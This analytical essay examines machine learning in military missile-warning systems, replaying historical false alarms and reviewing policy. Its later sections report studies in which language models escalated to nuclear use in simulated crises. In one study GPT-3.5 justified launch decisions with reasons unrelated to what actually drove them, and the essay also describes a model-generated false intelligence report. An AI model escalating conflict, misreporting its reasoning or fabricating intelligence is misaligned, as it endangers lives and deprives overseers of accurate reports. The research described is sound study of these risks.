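Northrop Grumman's program, False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, classifies missile warning tracks as real or false. It compares dozens of features of each track, such as motion, speed and altitude, with what it has learned from operational records. The idea came from a Space Force team that won $3 million for it in an internal competition, towards a total budget of $5.4 million. Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, reported that personnel tracked more than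 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false ones for every real one. The developers planned to add the program to the existing system without disrupting its current algorithms.

The two workload figures are hard to reconcile. Together they imply only about five real events a month, but satellite launches alone averaged about 15 a month in 2022. The Space Force may have counted the 6,500 events and the 1,200 false ones at different stages of processing, or used a narrow definition of a real event.

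In a study of more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the program removed 80 per cent of the false ones and none of the real ones. At the Space Force's ratio, operators would still get about 240 false tracks for every real event. Sodders does not report how many of the tracks were real, which determines how reassuring the second result is. If the study had the same mix as daily operation, it included only about 83 real tracks. Losing none of 83 would show, at 95 per cent confidence, only that the program misses fewer than about 3.5 per cent of real events. If half the tracks were real, that limit would be below 0.01 per cent.

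Accounts also differ on what happens to tracks the program rejects. Sodders wrote that the aim was to reduce the false events "presented to operators", which suggests that some tracks would never reach the screen. Stengel said the system would mark a doubtful track but still show it to the operator, who would make the decision. An operator who sees every track can correct any mistake the program makes, but has to look at them all. Removing tracks would reduce that work, but nobody would be likely to notice a missile the program had wrongly removed.

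The Space Force expected to accept the software by March 2025, and Reim wrote in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that SBIRS ground stations would start using it in 2025. No public announcement appears to confirm that they did. In November 2026, Agahi still described it as software that Northrop Grumman had been developing in 2024.

Other ideas for this stage are less advanced. Reim reported in *LM To Prototype New Algorithms For OPIR Missile Tracking Satellites* that Lockheed Martin, which builds SBIRS satellites, won a $5.2 million contract to prototype algorithms that identify a missile's type from infrared data. It is not clear whether the algorithms use machine learning. Agahi also lists proposals to compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and to look for unusual patterns in sensor readings that might reveal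 a faulty sensor.

### Following weapons that can turn

Computers don't need machine learning to predict where a ballistic missile will land, because the missile coasts once its motors stop. A hypersonic glide vehicle's path is harder to predict because the vehicle can steer using the air after a rocket releases it high in the atmosphere.

For example, suppose a glider flying at 5 km a second starts to turn, with a sideways acceleration equal to that of gravity. After one minute it is about 18 km from where a straight-line prediction would put it, and after five minutes the error is more than 400 km. A computer can keep correcting its estimate as new detections arrive, but it cannot calculate a single landing place in advance. Machine learning might help by estimating which turns are likely, but engineers would need data from enough real flights to train it, and little of that data is public.

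A glider is also dimmer than a missile under power, because a satellite has to detect the heat of its surface rather than a rocket plume. Erwin, a journalist who covers military space programmes, quoted Jeff Schrader, a vice president at Lockheed Martin Space, on this problem. Schrader said Lockheed was developing machine-learning algorithms for Next-Gen OPIR, the planned successor to SBIRS, and could transfer them to satellites in low orbit to "look at and track dim targets". Operators could upload the algorithms after launch, which would let them update a satellite as new weapons appeared. Schrader was describing a plan and gave no test results.

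The newest large American warning radar does not seem to depend on machine learning. Combat Forces Command, the part of the Space Force that operates the warning sensors, accepted the Long Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska for missile warning in December 2025. The radar can track several objects at once and distinguish lethal from non-lethal ones. The command credited "proven ballistic missile defense algorithms" in its announcement and did not mention machine learning. The algorithms could still use it, but the word "proven" suggests older methods.

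### Combining the sensors

The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, asked for bids by 24 September 2026 on a project called the Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine. According to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026), the software should combine satellite images, radar data, live video and classified intelligence reports, and find connections that human analysts would miss. The office complained that existing tools have difficulty telling closely spaced objects apart and keeping their models of enemy weapons current.

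Each alert would carry a confidence score. The software would have to display results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. It should also support three modes: an analyst checks the alerts, a person supervises the process and can intervene, or the alerts feed an automated process. Military command systems could receive the results directly from the software as well as through an operator's screen. The request does not limit the software to advising people, but it covers threats to satellites and missile defence in general, so it does not mean that the Pentagon plans to automate the assessment of a nuclear attack.

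The system would be required to handle 20 to 30 megabytes of data a minute, with bursts of up to five gigabytes. The steady rate is roughly that of one high-definition video stream, far too little for the raw output of many satellites and radars. The software would therefore probably combine data that other computers had already filtered. If so, it could not recover a detection that one of them had discarded.

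Some of the ground equipment for such a system is in service. The Space Force's new system for processing infrared data, FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution), is meant to handle data from SBIRS and the newer satellites in low, medium and geosynchronous orbits. Space Operations Command announced that the warning squadron at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado had accepted the second FORGE delivery on 23 September 2025, which made processing faster and more automated. In April 2025 SciTec won $259 million to develop the FORGE framework further, according to Space Systems Command's *USSF strengthens Missile Warning Mission with FORGE Enterprise OPIR solution effort award*.

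Neither announcement mentions machine learning, but FORGE's design would make it easier to add. Separate applications process the data on a common platform, so engineers can add or replace one application without rebuilding the rest, which NORAD's programmers could not do with the 427M system.

### Informing commanders

Public evidence is thinnest for the last stage, in which officers turn sensor reports into advice for national leaders. Admiral Richard Correll heads Strategic Command, which took over responsibility for the nuclear forces when SAC closed in 1992. According to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, Correll told an intelligence conference that AI could supply decision-support tools and wargaming systems that quickly model missions for leaders. Correll also wanted AI to find patterns that people had missed, but said it would not replace humans for key decisions. The admiral said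 the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in putting new technology into use.

Senior officers also see a key role for AI in the command system of Golden Dome, the Trump administration's missile defence project, as Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reported in September 2026. Decisions about shooting down a missile and about whether to retaliate both start with data from the same sensors, so software bought for the first could easily end up informing the second. There is no public evidence that a language model writes summaries for NORAD's warning conferences, but their procedures are secret.

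### Why the armed forces want it

Officials mostly justify machine learning by the volume of data, which they expect to grow with new satellites. The Space Force asked for $6.4 billion for fiscal year 2027 to develop three groups of warning and tracking satellites, according to Breaking Defense's *Space Force programs supporting Golden Dome see big FY27 budget boost* (2026).

| Programme | Request for 2027 | Plans as of April 2026 |
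|---|---|---|
| Next-Gen OPIR | $1.5 billion | No money requested for two planned polar satellites |
| Medium orbit | $1.4 billion | About 30 satellites, the first nine to launch in early 2027 |
| Low orbit (Tracking Layer) | $3.56 billion | First satellites of the next batch to launch in 2026 |

These sums pay mainly for satellites and ground systems. The published figures do not show how much would go to machine learning. The ground side of the medium-orbit programme is also at an early stage. In November 2026, Singsit reported in *Kratos completes SRR for US Space Force missile-warning programme* that the contractor Kratos had finished reviewing the system's requirements, a step that normally comes before detailed design.

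The average workload in 2023 was not overwhelming, since 6,500 potential events a month is about one every seven minutes for the whole force. But launches come in bursts during a war, and dozens of additional satellites will produce more tracks, many of them of the same object. Volume is therefore a stronger argument for using machine learning in the system of the 2030s than in the current one.

Hypersonic weapons are another reason to use machine learning, and a good one for tracking. Correll named glide vehicles, cruise missiles and weapons that travel partly in orbit as threats that require integrated warning. In April 2026 the Department of the Air Force (2026) told Congress that China and Russia were expanding and modernising their nuclear forces. The department did not present this as an argument for machine learning, but larger arsenals would mean more objects to track in an attack.

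The hope that machine learning will give leaders more time is harder to assess. Faster software can save time only after the data arrive, because it cannot make a missile rise above the clouds or cross a radar's horizon any sooner. In the alarm of 3 June 1980, most of the delay came from people trying to decide which display to believe, so software that found and explained the contradiction between displays could have saved many minutes. Merely delivering an alert a few seconds sooner would add little to the few minutes a president might have in an attack by submarine.

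### Russia and China

No reliable public evidence shows that Russia or China uses machine learning to process missile warnings. Both have reasons to try it. Russian leaders would have even less time than American leaders to respond to a submarine attack, but Russia's small satellite fleet gives it less data to sort and fewer examples for training a program.

China is building a warning system almost from scratch. Vladimir Putin said in October 2019 that Russia was helping. The Pentagon has reported for several years that China is moving towards being able to launch on warning, with radars and infrared satellites to detect an attack. A new system could include machine learning from the start, without the old computers that delayed the Americans, but China has not published enough about its software to show whether it does.

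### What policy forbids and leaves open

Current American policy leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to humans but permits AI in the warning system. In a joint statement in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that AI should not have authority to launch nuclear weapons, as Keating (2026) notes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*. The statement did not restrict how computers process warning data. Congress made the same distinction in Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025. The section allows AI in early warning and strategic communications while preserving human judgement over "critical decisions like the employment of nuclear weapons", according to *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* by Encode, an advocacy group that helped draft the provision. A program that hid a real launch from operators, or gave a false one a high confidence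 score, would not break either commitment as long as a person made the final decision.

The Biden administration went further in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, promising to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing the president's decision or carrying it out. This could cover NORAD's judgement that an attack is under way, though perhaps not the removal of a single track from a screen. A later president can change this policy without Congress.

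Congress may tighten the law. The defence act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, has a subtitle on AI, but the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists that subtitle under cyberspace, not nuclear forces. For the 2027 act, a Senate committee approved new rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). By mid-October 2026, the full House had passed its version, but only a committee had approved the Senate's, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

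## How would a machine-learning warning system have handled these alarms?

Of the four main alarms, only the one in September 1983 began with software misreading a natural signal. It is therefore the only one that could clearly have been prevented by a better classifier, a program that sorts signals into classes such as "missile" and "not missile". Any more detailed answer is a thought experiment, because the original sensor data are not public and independent researchers cannot run a modern program on them. The outputs in the table are guesses based on what is known about each alarm.

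| Alarm | What the model would receive | Where it would sit | Probable output |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | The simulated attack | In NORAD's computers, after the test data entered | Attack |
| June 1980 | Sensor data with no missiles | Before the faulty multiplexer | No attack, although SAC's display would still show missiles |
| September 1983 | Infrared flashes over the American missile fields | At the satellite ground station | Missile launches, perhaps with high confidence |
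| January 1995 | The radar track of a real rocket | At the Olenegorsk radar | Ballistic missile, probably landing at sea |

### Training on simulated attacks

In November 1979, the result would have depended on where the classifier was installed. At a satellite ground station, it would have received data showing no launches and raised no alarm. But it would have added little, because SAC and the NMCC already had the satellite data and noticed in under a minute that it conflicted with the warning. Inside NORAD's 427M system, the classifier would have received the same simulated missile data as the displays.

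A classifier inside 427M would probably have scored the test data as an attack. Engineers can train a program to recognise single missiles from recordings of test launches, but nobody has ever recorded a mass nuclear attack, so they would have to simulate one. Test scenarios for warning software are also meant to look like a real attack, so the test data would closely match the program's training simulations. More realistic simulations would improve the training but also make this mistake more likely.

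Engineers might instead try to train the program to tell simulations from real attacks, for example by the simulations' lack of stray noise. But if all its examples of a mass attack are simulations, it cannot learn the difference. It might then classify a real attack as a test, which would be a far worse error than the false alarm.

Authenticating the source of the data would deal with the fault more directly. Each sensor would send its data with a code calculated from the data and a secret number shared only with the live system. The live system would repeat the calculation and reject any data with the wrong code. Unlike NORAD's cyclic redundancy check, such a code would have blocked the simulated missile data, provided the test computer did not have the secret number.

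Authentication might not have stopped the leak of test data on 6 March 1980. That data came through a real ground station with a switch in the wrong position, so it could have carried a valid code. To prevent this, the station would have needed separate secret numbers for tests and live operation, and somebody could still have selected the wrong one. Authentication also establishes only where data came from. In 1983 the sunlight reached a genuine satellite, so the false launch reports would have carried a valid code.

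### A fault after the analysis

A classifier of sensor data would not have prevented the alarms of June 1980. It would have correctly reported no missiles throughout, but the faulty circuit would then have changed the zeros in NORAD's outgoing messages. If those messages had included the classifier's estimate as a two-digit percentage, the circuit could also have changed a 00 per cent chance of attack to 20 or 22.

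A second program, trained on years of NORAD's outgoing messages, could have flagged unusual ones. Nearly all the messages would have reported zero missiles, so the program would have flagged the false report of 2,020 at once, but it would have flagged a report of a real attack just as quickly. To tell the two apart, it would have had to compare each message with the data used to produce it. NORAD's ordinary programs made that comparison after the alarms, and the cyclic redundancy check is even simpler.

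Machine learning might have been more useful for comparing NORAD's warnings with the direct sensor feeds. A simple rule could flag every mismatch, but some mismatches were routine because NORAD and the other posts used different software and sometimes assessed the same detection differently. A program trained on these routine mismatches might have flagged 2,020 missiles on one line and none on the other as unusual. But officers reached the same conclusion within minutes, so a correct alert from the program would have shortened the alarm only if they could have acted on it under their checklists.

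### An unfamiliar reflection

In September 1983, a classifier would have received the same misleading signal as Oko's software, and its output would have depended on its training data. The Soviet recordings covered few equinoxes, so they might not have included any mirror-like reflections of sunlight from high clouds. Engineers call a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use "distribution shift".

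It might seem that a program would be unsure about a signal unlike any in its training data, but its stated confidence can rise instead. Many classifiers combine their measurements into a score and convert the score into a confidence between 0 and 1:

Confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

Suppose that a very simple classifier measures only brightness, and that training has set the score at 2 × (brightness − 5).

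| Source | Brightness | Score | Stated confidence that it is a missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sunlit cloud | 3 | −4 | 2% |
| Missile | 7 | 4 | 98% |
| Mirror-like reflection | 10 | 10 | 99.995% |

The confidence is highest for the reflection, which was not in the training data, because the formula measures how far a signal lies on the missile side of the dividing line, not how closely it resembles a known missile. A real classifier would use many measurements, including motion, and might reject a flash that stayed in one place. But high confidence in an unfamiliar signal can occur with any number of measurements.

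A program with this fault can still look well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it issues 10,000 alerts at 99 per cent confidence and 9,900 are correct. It is perfectly calibrated on average, but the 100 false alerts could include all 20 that came from reflections.

The mix of training examples also affects the stated confidence. Engineers often train classifiers on roughly equal numbers of real and false detections, because a program may learn little about a very rare class. A stated confidence of 99 per cent then means odds of 99 to 1 only for that mix. At the Space Force's reported ratio of 1,200 false events for every real one, the same evidence gives odds of 99 to 1,200, or a chance of about 8 per cent. Engineers can correct for this if they know the ratio of false to real events in operation, but nobody knows that ratio for nuclear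 attacks.

A separate check for unfamiliar inputs would probably have helped. Such a check measures how far a signal lies from the training examples. If the brightness of known missiles varies around 7 with a standard deviation of 1, only about 1 missile in 740 is brighter than 10, so the check would flag a reflection that bright. But it would also flag a new missile with a more powerful motor. The flag would mean only that the stated confidence is unreliable, so an officer would still have to decide whether the signal was a missile. Petrov already had to make that decision, because he distrusted the computer's top reliability rating.

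More varied training data would have made the program less likely to mistake reflected sunlight for a missile. With recordings from many seasons, engineers could have labelled reflections as false detections and retrained the program. But a rare alignment of sun, cloud and satellite may not occur while anyone is collecting data. A second satellite at another angle, like the one the Soviet Union added in 1984, can help even with a reflection nobody has seen. However, the classifiers for both satellites could make the same mistake if engineers trained them on the same faulty simulations.

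Programmers could also have included a rule based on Petrov's argument that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Chatham House accepts that warning algorithms could take account of the number of missiles, but doubts that programmers can foresee every case or ensure that a system trained in one environment will work in another. Petrov told *Time* in 2015 that the Soviet system had itself been built to rule out false alarms. An enemy who learned of the five-missile rule could also open an attack with five missiles.

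### A correct detection without its context

In January 1995 a classifier could have correctly identified the object on the radar as a rocket and still have raised the alarm. If it had been trained on the radar tracks of known rockets, it might well have matched the object to a Trident missile, because its training examples would have included no research rocket of that size from Andøya.

Fast trajectory prediction would have removed some of the worry. Once the last motor had stopped, ordinary physics was enough to calculate where the rocket would land, and a program could have updated, every second, the odds that another stage would fire. Suppose a Trident whose third motor has not yet fired has a 90 per cent chance of firing it in the next ten seconds. Each ten seconds without acceleration cuts the odds of a third stage tenfold, so after 30 seconds they are a thousandth of what they were.

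Officers needed Norway's launch notice to rule out an attack. The landing place was not enough, since a warhead could have exploded high above the Arctic to blind the radars. A database could have matched the notice to the rocket's track in a fraction of a second, because the launch site, launch time and impact area all fit the announcement. But someone would first have had to enter the notice, and the alarm most likely happened because nobody passed it on.

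Language models could help with this, because they can read every diplomatic note and warning to sailors and extract the coordinates and times. But if a model entered a notice wrongly, a real attack might look harmless, and even Norway's correct notice left a window of 189 hours that an enemy could have exploited. Displaying a notice from the database beside the track would be safer than removing the track from the screen.

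### Consistency and missing data

The most relevant tests from 2026 were mostly of general-purpose language models, not programs trained on infrared or radar data. The results apply more directly to software that would combine images, sensor data and written intelligence, such as the alert system the Pentagon invited bids for that year.

Such software would need to be right consistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When they had to get all four of four attempts right, across repeated tries and close variants of a task, their average fell to 85.8 per cent.

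Small random errors could account for most of this drop. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will be right four times in a row about 89 per cent of the time. A warning system has to make far more than four decisions. At the Space Force's rate of 6,500 potential events a month, a 3 per cent error rate would produce nearly 200 mistakes.

Random errors are also the easiest to correct. An operator can run the model three times and take the majority answer, which would cut a 3 per cent error rate to about 0.3 per cent. This fails if the model makes the same mistake every time, as it might with a reflection that looks like a missile. Kelly and colleagues found that 73 per cent of wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped far less than it did with text and symbols. But they built their test from tasks that at least one model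 had failed, so its error rates are a poor guide to those of a specialised missile classifier.

Weather warnings offer a civilian parallel. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026) describes a replay of 117 cases, 69 with an official alert, 32 with none and 16 from outside the United States. The researchers counted both false alarms and false reassurance, in which a model wrongly suggests there is no danger. Adding an instruction about disclosure to the prompt did not reliably reduce false reassurance. In an earlier incident in Tucson, a model had filled a gap in its information with a confident claim. A missile warning program would make a similar error if it treated a broken satellite as one that had detected no launches.

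The weather researchers also had to log official alerts as they happened, because the National Weather Service's interface provides only active ones. A proper replay of the missile alarms would likewise need records made at the time. Unless the American and Russian governments kept the raw data, even they cannot test a modern classifier on these cases.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested how language models behave as leaders in a nuclear crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the 21 games. The models reached full-scale nuclear war only three times.

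The games included something like a false alarm. With a small probability, the simulation replaced a player's chosen action with a more violent one, and only that player knew it was an accident. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games. GPT-5.2 reached full-scale nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a lower-level choice. Opponents de-escalated after nuclear moves of any kind only a quarter of the time.

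GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This is worrying for warning systems, where leaders may have only minutes. But each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so Payne could not fully separate its effect from that of the rest of the scenario. The models were also playing to win, not judging whether a warning was real. Payne adds that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

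Inconsistency may be a more basic problem than aggression in an adviser. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models nuclear policy scenarios and asked each question five times. On questions about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 per cent of cases. The researchers left the models' normal randomness on and shuffled the order of the answer options, which explains some of the variation. An operator could turn the randomness off, but a small change in wording might still change the advice.

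The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues note that such differences may be strategically appropriate, which their test cannot determine. But the result shows that assumptions about a country can enter a model's advice without anyone having written them into a checklist.

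The language of the question can also affect a model's advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which a model advises one side and can end the contest by launching, with no retaliation. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

None of these experiments can show how officers would react to a model's advice. In discussing Payne's study, War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that such games provide data on language models, not on human behaviour in a crisis.

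### Would officers overrule the program?

The published experiment closest to Petrov's situation is Tao's undergraduate thesis, *AI-nuclear integration*. Tao put 113 people through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had one minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also saw an assessment supposedly from an AI system. In the last crisis, the indicators suggested little danger, but the AI assessment put the chance of a launch at 67 per cent and recommended a strike.

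| Advice the group had received | Share who launched in the last crisis |
|---|---|
| None | 8.8% |
| From an AI system that had been reliable so far | 31.4% |
| From an AI system that had failed badly once | 9.1% |

The groups were small. The percentages fit launches by 3 of 34, 11 of 35 and 4 of 44 people. Most participants had no relevant expertise. No group received the same advice from a human expert, so participants may have been deferring to any confident adviser, not specifically to a computer. The result is still good evidence that seeing a system fail can make people more willing to reject its advice, and Tao recommends showing such failures to operators during training.

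Petrov had seen Oko fail many times before the alarm. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) presents him as having avoided automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's advice. Tao's evidence suggests that an officer who had known only a reliable system would have been more likely to confirm the attack.

Tao gave the same task to two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. In the last crisis, neither model launched without the AI advice, but with advice from the reliable system GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. Both models are now several generations old, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 explained its decision by citing the indicators and did not mention the advice. An officer who asked such a system to justify a warning could get a plausible reason unrelated to how the system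 produced the warning.

The results also suggest that one model could repeat another's error. If a program that assesses warnings receives the output of a faulty classifier, an officer might mistake agreement between the two for independent confirmation. Tao therefore recommends running separate systems in parallel and training them differently.

The Patriot, an American air defence system, misclassified aircraft in combat during the Iraq war of 2003. Its software classified radar tracks automatically, using rules written by programmers rather than machine learning. On 23 March a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew, after the software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. On 2 April Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system identified a ballistic missile.

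A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they had to cover many types. The crew had about a minute to decide. Iraq's air force did not fly during the war, so an attack by a weapon that aircraft usually carry was unlikely. A crew with more time or more reason to distrust the software might have considered that, as Petrov considered how unlikely a five-missile attack was. The Patriot's classification was wrong in 2003, whereas people on the Vincennes in 1988 misread correct data from the computer.

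In 2026 a language model contributed to a different kind of military false alarm. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that circulated in the American military that spring, during the war with Iran, and falsely stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) stresses that the model was under direct human supervision. An analyst at Special Operations Command had used it to produce the report, and the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force.

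The ship had nothing to do with missile warning, but a false intelligence report could make a false missile warning more convincing. In Blair's account, NORAD needed two signs for high confidence and counted intelligence as one, so a false report from a language model could have supplied one of them. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue more broadly in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI could amplify blind spots in human thinking, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information.

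### How much does the technology matter?

The case for machine learning is that it could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) attributes this hope to AI's ability to process huge amounts of data quickly. A good classifier reduces the overlap between the scores of missiles and background. In the invented satellite example, a detection threshold of 3 gave 135 false detections and 23 missed launches. If a classifier increased the average score of missile plumes from 5 to 6, engineers could raise the threshold to 4 and get only 3 false detections with the same 23 misses.

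Northrop Grumman's test on past tracks suggests that such gains are possible. They would give operators more time for ambiguous cases. But an operator who rarely sees the program fail will also find it harder to doubt it, as the volunteers in Tao's experiment did.

In his article reconstructing the June 1980 alarms, Podvig doubts that AI changes the basic problem. He argues that people already make nuclear decisions using information processed by computers, and that it may not matter much whether AI did some of the processing. He thinks the design of the command system and its assumptions about the enemy matter more. The 1980 checklists, for example, had no option for distrusting the display. He would keep humans in the loop without overestimating what they can do.

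The replays mostly support Podvig's argument. Authentication in 1979, an error check in 1980 and a launch notice in 1995 would each have done more than a better classifier. Even in 1983, a second viewing angle would have offered protection without depending on the right training data.

Podvig's argument is weaker on whether officers could have recognized a false alarm, as he partly concedes. The false displays of 1980 contained absurdities, such as 220 missiles that had already landed, and engineers could trace the numbers to one minicomputer. Podvig imagines a display that instead showed an assessment by a sophisticated AI system. A call to NORAD might not have resolved the alarm if nobody there knew how the system had reached its assessment. A language model might also have turned the inconsistent numbers into a coherent account of an attack, removing some of the clues that made officers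 suspicious.

Even if officers fully understood the program, someone would have to decide how likely an attack must be before the system raises an alarm. If planners consider a missed attack R times as bad as a false alarm, the system should raise an alarm whenever the chance of an attack is above 1 ÷ (1 + R).

| How much worse a missed attack is (R) | Chance of attack that triggers an alarm |
|---|---|
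| 10 times | 9% |
| 100 times | 1% |
| 10,000 times | 0.01% |

A detection with an 8 per cent chance of being real would trigger an alarm if planners chose a ratio of 100, but not if they chose 10. Planners who fear that a surprise attack would destroy their forces will choose a high ratio. A better classifier can estimate the chance more accurately, but the ratio still depends on what planners believe about the enemy and about their own ability to survive an attack.
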